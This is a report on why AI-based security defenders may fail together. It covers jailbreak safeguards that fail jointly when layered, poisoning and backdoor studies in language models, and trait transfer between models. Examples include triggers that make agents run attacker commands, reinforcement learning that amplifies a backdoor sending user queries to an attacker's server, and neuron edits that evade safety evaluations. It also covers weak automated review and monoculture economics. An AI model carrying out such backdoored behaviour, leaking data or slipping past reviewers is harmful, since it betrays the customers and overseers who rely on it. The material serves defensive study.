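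The safeguards mostly failed together because some requests were easy to get through and others were hard. When the researchers adjusted for how often each request succeeded without safeguards, the average correlation among the six safeguards fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect. It makes a high correlation alone poor evidence of a common flaw. On a second model that refused harmful requests more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation, so the share due to difficulty depends on the model under attack.

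Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the six weaker safeguards together, and 57.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 64.7% against the best of the six alone. Multiplying their individual failure rates, as if they were independent, would predict about 14%. Counting only the requests that had beaten all six separately gives 47.3%. Five of the six had barely reduced the attacker's success when tested separately, so they had little protection to add. The layers also affected one another when they ran together, which separate tests could not detect.

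Layering also raised the number of false positives. The full set of seven safeguards refused 83% of a group of harmless requests. Separate tests had suggested 60%, and no single safeguard refused more than 39%. A system that blocks a request whenever any one defense flags it collects the false positives of all of them, whereas the 3-of-10 rule is meant to filter them out.

The experiment tested harmful requests, not threat feeds, on two older, fairly small models, so its percentages do not carry over to AI defenders. But the result for the strongest safeguard supports the point about attackers who choose. When the researchers switched to an attacker that rewrote its requests based on the model's replies, the share of attacks that got past that safeguard rose from 3% to 19%, even though this attacker made only about a thirtieth as many attempts.

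## Corruption that arrives through a common base model

Two organizations with different feeds and different security vendors can still depend on the same base model, as Ghanem pointed out. The first three steps of the argument then apply to the model: many defenders use it, an attacker can corrupt it, and the defenders act on its output without checking it independently. The evidence is strongest for the second step. Researchers have repeatedly planted hidden behavior in language models, but mostly in small ones, and they have tested it in chatbots and coding agents rather than security products.

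### From training data to a security product

In pretraining, a developer trains a base model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. A security company may then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as alerts that analysts have classified. Finally, the company connects the model to customers' data and gives it permission to act. Along the way, engineers save copies of the model's parameters, called checkpoints.

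| Stage | How corruption could enter | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone publishes or alters web pages that the developer later collects | The developer, if its filters recognize the pages |
| Base model | Someone alters a checkpoint through a stolen account or a storage system | Anyone who can compare it with the original |
| Adapted model | Someone supplies false examples for fine-tuning | The security company, by checking the examples or testing the model |
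| Security product | The product inherits what the model has learned | The customer, from wrong verdicts or unexpected network traffic |

The web is the easiest of these places for an outsider to reach. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) explains that some large datasets are spread over many servers, so an attacker who controls one server can change part of a dataset at any time. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

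The customer at the end of the chain can check the least. It rarely knows what data the model was trained on, and if it rents access to the model over the internet, it also cannot inspect the parameters.

The harm one corrupted model could do depends on how many security products use it, which is uncertain. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so some products must share one. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, argues that governments, militaries and firms increasingly rely on data and models they do not fully control, but this general argument does not show how many products share a model. A useful count would have to record which version each product uses, because corrupting one version may leave the previous one untouched. Some products use several models for different tasks, and a vendor can switch models without telling its customers.

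### Why a learned behavior is harder to find and remove

The experiments mostly concern backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. For example, a model that sorts alerts might work normally but close any alert whose log contains a certain phrase. An attacker who knows the phrase could include it in any attack, against any product that inherited the backdoor. A false indicator is much less flexible, since it usually concerns one address or file.

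Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor. If the trigger appears in one of every million ordinary inputs, a company that tests the model on 10,000 of them has about a 1% chance of including it. If the trigger never occurs in ordinary text, the chance is zero. Hershkovitz warns that an attacker could plant a backdoor long before a crisis and leave it dormant until then.

Removing corruption from a base model is harder than deleting a false entry from a feed, because the developer may have to retrain the model. Hershkovitz describes the alternatives, such as pruning parts of the model or making it unlearn specific data, as immature and costly.

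This difference is smaller when customers rent the model from its developer, because the developer can replace it for all of them at once, much as a feed operator can correct an entry. Products that run their own copies need separate updates. Defenders who discover the trigger can also remove it from the model's input while they wait for a new version, unless the trigger is ordinary text that the model needs to read.

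### What 250 documents did

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, showed that an attacker can poison a model by controlling a much smaller share of its training data than researchers used to assume. Researchers had thought the attacker would need a fixed percentage, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

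With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger but otherwise wrote normally. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, which made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. If the attack had required 0.1% of that data, the attacker would have had to plant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many.

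The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than the percentage when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A security company therefore cannot assume that a large set of clean examples will cancel out the effect of a few poisoned ones.

A security product that produced gibberish would fail visibly, as Cloudflare's newer proxy did, although an attacker might still use the trigger to stop an AI defender from analyzing a malicious email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behavior such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training.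 In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the behavior.

### Whether later training removes the behavior

Several studies in 2026 examined whether poisoning survives later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The poisoned documents taught the models to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string of characters, and the other was a certain company's name in a file path, which can occur in an ordinary request without the attacker's help.

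| Poisoned documents | Trigger | Prompts on which the largest agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the data) | Company name in a file path | 92.7% |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of the data) | Rare string | 10.5% |
| 2,500 (0.0005% of the data) | Rare string | 1.4%, in a single training run |

These percentages overstate how often the agent would obey on a single try, because a prompt counts as a success if any of its 32 tries succeeded. The 92.7% could correspond to a success rate per try as low as 2.9%. The measure is more suitable for an attacker who can keep trying than for one who has a single chance to get past an AI defender.

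Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but had a far weaker effect. This may be because running a specific command is harder to learn than producing gibberish, or because Hu and colleagues measured the behavior after post-training. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell why.

The backdoor did not show up in ordinary tests. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and the poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of harmless tasks. Documents that stated the false rule in ordinary prose were more effective than imitations of conversations and are harder to filter out.

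With the file-path trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% for the smallest model to 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but three small models are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Their models all went through the same post-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether several security companies, each adapting a corrupted base model in its own way, would all end up with the same backdoor.

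Later training can also remove a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning data produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. The backdoor stopped working after the researchers trained the model on clean pairs of better and worse answers, a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO barely affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied, which came from pretraining and involved a different behavior, so a developer cannot infer from either result that DPO will remove a backdoor from a particular model.

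In one case, clean training made the problem worse. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data that included examples of sending the user's question to an attacker's server and using the reply. At first, the models did this on at most 0.2% of questions. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score on a task. The server gave correct answers, so contacting it raised the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 came to contact it on about 98% of the training questions and 13% of questions from other sources.

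An AI defender with this habit could leak details of its customers' incidents even as its answers improved. The server's replies could also change the model. When the replies included insecure code for Qwen3-8B to copy, the share of insecure code in the model's answers to new questions rose from 6% to 72%. In a similar test, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy a product advertisement but still sent its questions to the server.

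The attack works only if the attacker poisons the model before reinforcement learning and the developer lets the model reach the internet during training. When the researchers started from a model trained on a lower share of poisoned examples, reinforcement learning did not strengthen the behavior. Early monitoring could miss the attack, because Qwen3-8B never contacted the server during the first 144 training steps but did so almost every time by step 300.

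Automated review helped little. Lai and colleagues had another AI model look for problems in a sample of the training transcripts, and only one of the 22 it flagged was a real instance of the attack. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught it. A log of the servers the model contacted would also have been worth checking.

### Poisoned datasets and altered checkpoints

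In November 2026, Microsoft published two pieces of research on these dangers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned post-training datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The same danger applies to an AI defender with permission to run commands.

The other study's technique, Lazarus, alters a finished model directly and needs no poisoned data. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), the researchers changed fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, explains that the model had rarely used these neurons. The researchers repurposed them to recognize a trigger and make the agent issue an attacker's command. In one example, a change of date activated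 the backdoor during a routine task. The model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations.

An attacker would need a way to alter the stored model, such as a compromised account. Changes to one company's copy affect only that company's products, but everyone who downloads a model could be affected if the attacker alters the copy its developer distributes. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the technique.

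Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the suspicious changes when asked to look for them, but reliable detection required comparing the model with the unaltered original. Pogorelec reports that legitimate fine-tuning changes the parameters broadly, while this kind of backdoor makes large changes in a few places. A security company can therefore compare its adapted model with the base model it started from. This does not help if the base model was already corrupt, because there is no clean original to compare it with. Model signing, which can show that a file has not changed since its release, has the same limitation.

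Defenders without a clean original can look for signs of a backdoor in the model itself. Microsoft found that a trigger can "hijack" a model's attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of the input most influence its next word, so that the model focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt. The Hacker News (2026) reports two further signs: the model's output becomes much less random when the trigger is present, and the model tends to output memorized pieces of the poisoned data, including the trigger. The last sign is especially useful because it could help a defender find an unknown trigger. But inspecting attention requires access to the model's internal workings, which customers who rent a model usually lack.

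### Traits that pass between models

Corruption can also spread when one model produces training data for another. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the numbers from its output and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student sometimes became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned cats.

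In experiments, student models picked up a teacher model's bias from training data that showed no visible sign of it. If this happened with security models, a vendor could check every training example and still pass on the bias. However, the effect occurred mostly when the teacher and student shared a base model. When researchers trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared.

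Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile even when models shared a base. In their experiments, it appeared only with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's parameters, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. In one test, a student model named the wolf 50.4% of the time when these instructions matched the ones from its training, but only 12.9% of the time without them, compared with 8.9% before training. Because many companies fine-tune with LoRA, the effect could still occur in practice, but an attacker could not easily rely on it.

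Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed a more robust version in *Phantom Transfer*. Their teacher models gave short answers to ordinary requests while secretly favoring a country, religion or politician. The researchers removed every answer in which they could detect the preference, but student models from other companies still acquired it. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, for example, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favorite in 96% of tests, while a student trained on clean data never did. The strength of the effect varied widely, and Gemma 4 named Reagan only 6% of the time.

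None of the 11 data-cleaning methods tested reliably stopped the transfer. It survived when another model paraphrased every answer, and when a filter was given the exact details of how the attack worked and what its target was. Audits of the finished models sometimes detected the transfer.

The attacker needs much more control over the data than in the 250-document study. The main experiments used only poisoned examples, and in mixed datasets the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. The effect was about as strong with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 as with 4,000 out of 10,000. The two studies may differ because clean data rarely contains a backdoor's unusual trigger and so doesn't weaken the backdoor, whereas ordinary answers can dilute a general preference.

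An attacker could gain this much control if a security company has another model write most of its training examples. The preferences in the experiment were also much simpler than a bias toward treating certain attacks as harmless, and the study did not try to transfer such a bias. But if one did transfer, security companies that had deliberately chosen different base models could still end up sharing it by buying training examples from the same supplier or generating them with the same teacher.

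## Monoculture: whether uniform defences are worse than varied ones

A monoculture is a population of decision-makers that rely on the same system or on very similar ones. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a crop of a single variety. Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* says the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply it to computers, in 1997. AI defenders built on one base model would form a monoculture even if they used different feeds. Security researchers have long disagreed about how dangerous monocultures are, and economists and philosophers have since joined the debate.

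### Monoculture, market concentration and correlated failure

A market is concentrated if a few sellers make most of the sales, which is different from a monoculture. If ten security companies each have a tenth of the market and all license the same model, the market isn't concentrated, but their customers form a monoculture. Conversely, one company could serve the whole market with products so different that they share few flaws.

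Monoculture can cause correlated failure, but varied systems can also fail together, as the students' 27 missile programs did. Identical systems can fail separately if they receive different inputs. For example, two copies of an AI defender may disagree about a server if only one customer's logs show years of payroll traffic with it. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes this point about ordinary computers in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), noting that the Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of its more than a billion possible victims. The others ran the same operating system, but many had different firewalls, antivirus programs or settings.

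Nobody has set a threshold for how much uniformity makes a monoculture. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* says people mostly rely on knowing it when they see it. In a workshop report for the US Air Force, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), the computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider defined a monoculture as an environment where most systems run apparently identical software "for some or all services". By this definition, a group of companies can be a monoculture in email even if they use different threat detection software.

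### The case against uniform software

The best-known attack on software monoculture is by Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*. It was aimed at Microsoft, and its publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, although the seven authors, one of them Schneier, reached their conclusions independently. Their argument has five premises:

1. Nearly all personal computers run one operating system. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002.
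2. An attack that works on one of these computers works on nearly all of them. The Nimda and Slammer worms spread quickly because they had to guess very little about the next computer.
3. Spare computers do not help if they have the same flaw. Redundancy protects against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach every copy.
4. Using several kinds of system limits how far one attack can spread.
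5. Customers cannot easily leave Windows, because their programs and files depend on it and the people they work with use it too. The market will therefore not produce variety by itself.

They concluded that governments should treat competition policy as part of security policy and help to break up the monoculture.

The third premise applies directly to AI defenders, since adding another copy of the same model gives little protection against an attack designed for that model. The Storm worm showed that the second premise is too strong. The fifth is probably weaker for AI than it was for Windows, because a security company can often replace the base model in its product without customers having to change anything.

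### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Geer and colleagues were worried about attacks, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a monoculture can do harm even without an attack or any other unusual event. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own private ranking or a common algorithm that is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Private rankings err independently, but two firms that use the algorithm get the same ranking.

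Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 2 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A ranking is either correct or overlooks the best candidate, putting her last and leaving the other two in order. Private rankings are correct 60% of the time and the algorithm 80%. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| | Other firm uses its private ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its private ranking | 5.2 | 4.8 |
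| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. They then average 5.0 each, but would have averaged 5.2 if both had kept their less accurate private rankings. The best candidate goes unhired 20% of the time when both firms use the algorithm, compared with 16% (40% × 40%) when they use private rankings, because then both firms have to overlook her separately.

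If the algorithm were correct more than 84% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it, so a common tool is not always harmful. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that however accurate the private rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt and that would leave them worse off. The proof assumes that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice in either is better on average than its second choice. It also assumes that the firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

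Two companies that warn each other about new phishing campaigns can be safer with different detectors than with a better one they share. If each company's detector independently detects 60% of campaigns, together they detect 84%. If both switch to a common tool that detects 80%, each company detects more on its own, but the share of campaigns that neither detects rises from 16% to 20%. The companies are safer with their own detectors if warnings arrive in time to protect the other company, but safer with the common tool if warnings always arrive too late.

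### Where uniformity helps

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that the usual fear of software monocultures oversimplifies. Their workshop report explains why. In 2007 the Air Force was planning to put nearly the same software on all its new desktop computers, and it asked a group of experts whether this was wise. The report sorts attacks into three classes:

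| Type of attack | What it exploits | Effect of uniformity |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration attack | A mistake in how someone set up the system | Helps the defender, because experts can prepare one good configuration for everyone |
| Technology attack | A flaw in the software itself | Helps the attacker, because every copy has the flaw |
| Trust attack | One machine's trust in another | Helps the defender, because variety gives the attacker more ways to get in |

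The third row reverses the farming comparison. A diseased plant in a varied field may infect only its own kind, but an attacker who breaks into any one computer on a network can often use it to reach the others. If the computers have different flaws, the attacker can start with whichever computer is easiest to break into.

The experts thought that configuration attacks were probably the most common, though they had no data to confirm it. They advised the Air Force to go ahead, and to expect attackers to turn to flaws in the software next. To defend against this, they recommended artificial diversity, which means automatically making random changes to each copy of a program without affecting what it does. Windows Vista, for example, could place parts of the operating system at random locations in memory, so that an attack written for one copy would usually fail on another. An attack that would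 have broken in often causes a crash instead, so the method is of little help where the system has to keep running.

AI defenders can benefit from uniformity in the same way. An experienced team could decide once which actions an AI agent may take without approval, and hundreds of companies could use the team's settings. Artificial diversity is harder to apply to AI systems. Moving a program's data around in memory can defeat an attack that depends on knowing where the data is, but a false claim about a domain doesn't depend on where data is stored.

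The workshop report also describes successful technical standards as a form of monoculture, because attackers have good reason to look for flaws in something everyone has adopted. On this view, the common formats organizations use to exchange indicators create some uniformity, even if the products that read them vary widely.

### Hiring, lending and the usual objections

Monoculture also has defenders outside computer security. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examined the main objections to it and found them weaker than critics had supposed. They mostly consider hiring, and compare a monoculture with a "polyculture", in which each firm uses a different algorithm. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper.

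The most common objection to a monoculture is that a single algorithm can exclude someone from every job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether firms use the same algorithm or different ones. Firms with the same ranking cannot all hire the same person, so a runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. A monoculture may leave out different people than varied algorithms would, but whether it is more likely to exclude a whole social group depends on how biased the available algorithms are.

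A second objection is that a single algorithm gives people one big target to game, for instance by improving their score without becoming better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can also game a polyculture by concentrating on one firm's algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan take the objection about information more seriously. Several independent judgments contain more information than one, and different systems try different options. A system that always picks what looks best may never discover that it was wrong to dismiss an option. They prove that, in a simple choice between two options, separate groups that do not share their experience are more likely in the long run to produce enough evidence to identify the better one.

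But a monoculture can recover much of this information by using an ensemble, a single system that combines the judgments of several. In simulations with 1,000 job candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people. Firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan concede that building such an ensemble may be impractical, because someone has to collect all the information that the separate systems would have used.

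They also expect competition to limit the damage. A firm can cheaply hire good candidates whom the common algorithm overlooks, so firms have a reason to look for independent information. Citing later work on such markets, they report that when firms choose freely among the available rankings, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible, and usually much closer to it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also gives a tight bound on this loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models.

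### When an attacker chooses the input

Hedden and Raghavan's answer to the objection about exclusion assumes a fixed number of jobs, each of which only one person can hold. They point out that film awards are different, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor. Blocking a domain is like giving an award, because any number of companies can block the same one. If a thousand companies use the same AI defender and it wrongly classifies a small shop's new domain as malicious, all of them can block it. Varied defenders might make just as many false blocks in total, but they would be less likely to cut one shop off from all its customers. The objection is therefore stronger in security than in hiring.

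Gaming is also a bigger problem here than in hiring. An applicant who fools a hiring algorithm gets one job, but an attacker who finds a disguise that fools a common detector can use it against every customer. Hedden and Raghavan's reply still holds for an attacker who needs only one victim, since that attacker can look for the weakest defender in a varied population. It doesn't hold for an attacker who wants to reach everyone, because varied defences would force that attacker to find a way past each defender.

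Variety helps against such an attacker only if the defenders really differ. Ghanem cites experiments by Demontis and colleagues in which inputs designed to fool one machine-learning model also fooled others, more often when the models were more similar in structure. An attacker may therefore be able to practice on a freely available model and then attack a product built on a similar one.

The reply about ensembles applies only partly here. An ensemble can correct errors that one of its members makes alone, but if every company uses the same ensemble, the attacker can practice against it. If all its members use the same threat feed, one false entry can mislead them all. The designer also has to choose how to combine the members' verdicts. If any one member could block a domain, the ensemble would accumulate every member's false positives, as happened with the seven AI safeguards.

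Competition probably produces less variety in security than in hiring. A company gains something from using an unusual product if attackers design their attacks for the most popular one. But when that product is the first to detect a new attack, much of the benefit goes to other companies that receive the warning without paying for it.

The objection about exploration also becomes stronger. Firms that share a ranking of job candidates still have to hire people further down the list, so they learn something about those people. Nothing forces AI defenders to examine the alerts they rank low. If they all close a certain type of alert without investigating it, nobody collects the evidence that would show it is sometimes a real attack.

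Monoculture can make flaws easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan note that bias is easier to find and remove when all outcomes come from one algorithm. Similarly, when customers share an AI defender, its vendor can correct a flaw for all of them at once.

### How alike language models are

If language models from different companies all made the same mistakes, buying from different companies would add little variety. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on many right answers.

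| Set of models | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement on errors was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across different companies and architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

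Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure. It starts from the agreement one would expect from two models with the same accuracy but independent errors:

*similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

For example, two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would by chance both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, and so agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability each model gave every option. They too found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

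They also found that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. A company that has one AI model review another's security verdicts may therefore get a weaker check than it expects, even if the two models have different names.

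Forecasts seem to show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro concluded that the three models functioned as a single forecaster with some random variation.

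Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, human forecasts moved in the direction of the models' forecasts, but no more than one would expect from people moving toward the truth. This is weak evidence about ordinary users, because the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated and the forecasters were skilled enough to beat all three models.

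The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, so all forecasters' errors on an event include the same outcome. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen. Their guesses vary randomly and independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.86, even though neither forecaster is biased.

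### The choice of baseline

A measure of excess agreement compares observed agreement with a baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the result depends heavily on the baseline, and that no baseline is correct for every purpose. Their main example is question difficulty.

Suppose half the questions in a test are hard, and two models each correctly answer all the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones. Both models score 80%. Based on accuracy alone, we would expect them to agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions. But if their errors on the hard questions are independent, they agree on 52% of those and on all the easy ones, which makes 76% overall. The extra 8 points come entirely from differences in difficulty between questions, an effect that Eckhardt and Lee described.

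Jo and colleagues reanalyzed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Their new baseline predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly:

*chance of a correct answer = Φ(a × θ + d)*

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is higher for easier questions, and *a* measures how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Once the baseline accounted for question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

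This doesn't mean that the models were independent. Researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that most models get wrong because of a shared blind spot looks hard. Monoculture is therefore harder to measure when more of the models share the same blind spots. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models' answers seemed to have almost nothing in common beyond what ability and difficulty explained. The similarity among OpenAI's models became visible when they added other companies' models, some of which correctly answered questions that OpenAI's models got wrong.

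Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Analysts must therefore decide beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as normal, and check whether their conclusions hold under other reasonable choices. On the Hugging Face data, Jo and colleagues still found two clusters of models, which reflected developer and model family. Differences in accuracy or subject knowledge did not explain the clusters, so some monoculture is probably real. On the HELM data, they could not tell whether the models were independent or merely too similar for the test to detect dependence.

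The right baseline for choosing AI defenders depends on the decision. A company estimating how many attacks will get past both of its defenders needs the raw rate of joint failure, because a missed attack does the same damage whether it was hard for every defender or hit a blind spot the two share. If the company is deciding whether to replace one of them, it has to account for how hard the attacks are, since a different model may also miss the hard ones.

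### What mixing models achieves

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) compares 38 models on ten benchmarks and allows for part of this problem. To estimate how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance, it uses how often the other 36 models agreed on wrong answers to the same question. This baseline allows for questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, but like Jo and colleagues' estimates of difficulty, it still depends on which models are in the set.

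Tieman and Markou wanted to predict shared errors without testing the models on the task itself. They gave the models 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. Responses that share a lot of structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They then removed the part of the result that depended only on the responses' length and the characters they contained.

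Pairs of models that differed more by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The association was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and for similarity in the meaning of responses. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the researchers held this measure constant. Groups of five models chosen for their diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by voting than other groups of similar ability. The study did not cover agents that use tools, so the gain for AI defenders could be larger or smaller.

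Choosing models by their maker is a cruder method. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, the model they descend from, the training method and vendor, the surrounding tools and documents, the way they check their work, and the standard they check it against. Buying from a second vendor changes the vendor and training method, and perhaps part of the model's ancestry, but companies often train on much the same public data. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same kinds of error.

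In experiments by Ron, Nogueira and their colleagues, voting among AI-written programs also helped only partly. None of this helps much when the error comes from outside the models, as happened with the false write-ups that misled models from three different companies.

Ghanem therefore recommends checks that do not rely on a language model, where available. For example, a program that tests for memory errors doesn't share a language model's tendencies, but it finds only the kinds of error its designers had in mind.

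### Several models from one set of data

Security companies cannot always obtain separate training data, because there may be only one good collection of examples of a new kind of attack. In *Monoculture Robust Learning* (November 2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold asked whether a developer could train several models on one dataset so that they all fail together as rarely as models trained on separate datasets. They proved that the answer depends on why a model fails.

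Training usually involves random choices, such as the model's starting point. If a model misjudges a case because of an unlucky random choice, retraining it with new choices may correct the error. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works for "replicable" training methods, which almost always produce the same model from different samples of data if the random choices stay the same. With such a method, the data has little influence on whether the model gets a particular case right, so each new set of random choices is nearly an independent attempt. The chance that every model fails on that case therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of models.

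If the data contains nothing about the case, retraining cannot help. Suppose one in every 1,000 attacks is of a rare type, and a developer collects 1,000 examples at random. There is a 37% chance that none is of the rare type, in which case every model trained on them may miss it. The developer needs about 4,600 examples to reduce this chance to 1%. Cohen and colleagues proved that in the worst case no training method can avoid this need for more data.

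The theorems cover yes-or-no decisions and assume the data is a random sample. An attacker who can remove or relabel the examples of one type of attack breaks that assumption, and collecting more data from the same source may not fix the problem.

### What variety costs

Most companies run uniform systems to save money. As Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* explains, one system is cheaper to buy and maintain, staff need less training, and its parts work together more easily. Schneier, who had co-written the 2003 critique of monoculture, argued seven years later that it had played down the cost of diversity. He thought one operating system configured well by experts was far more secure than two set up by less expert staff. He also thought two products were little better than one, because diversity in nature comes from hundreds of varieties.

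A second product also gives attackers a second set of flaws. Suppose two products each have an independent 10% chance per year of containing a flaw that attackers can use. If a company uses both on a network where breaking into one computer gives access to all the others, its yearly risk rises from 10% to 19%. If the second product is weaker, with a 20% chance, the total risk is 28%. The extra product makes the company less safe unless the company limits what one compromised computer can do to the others.

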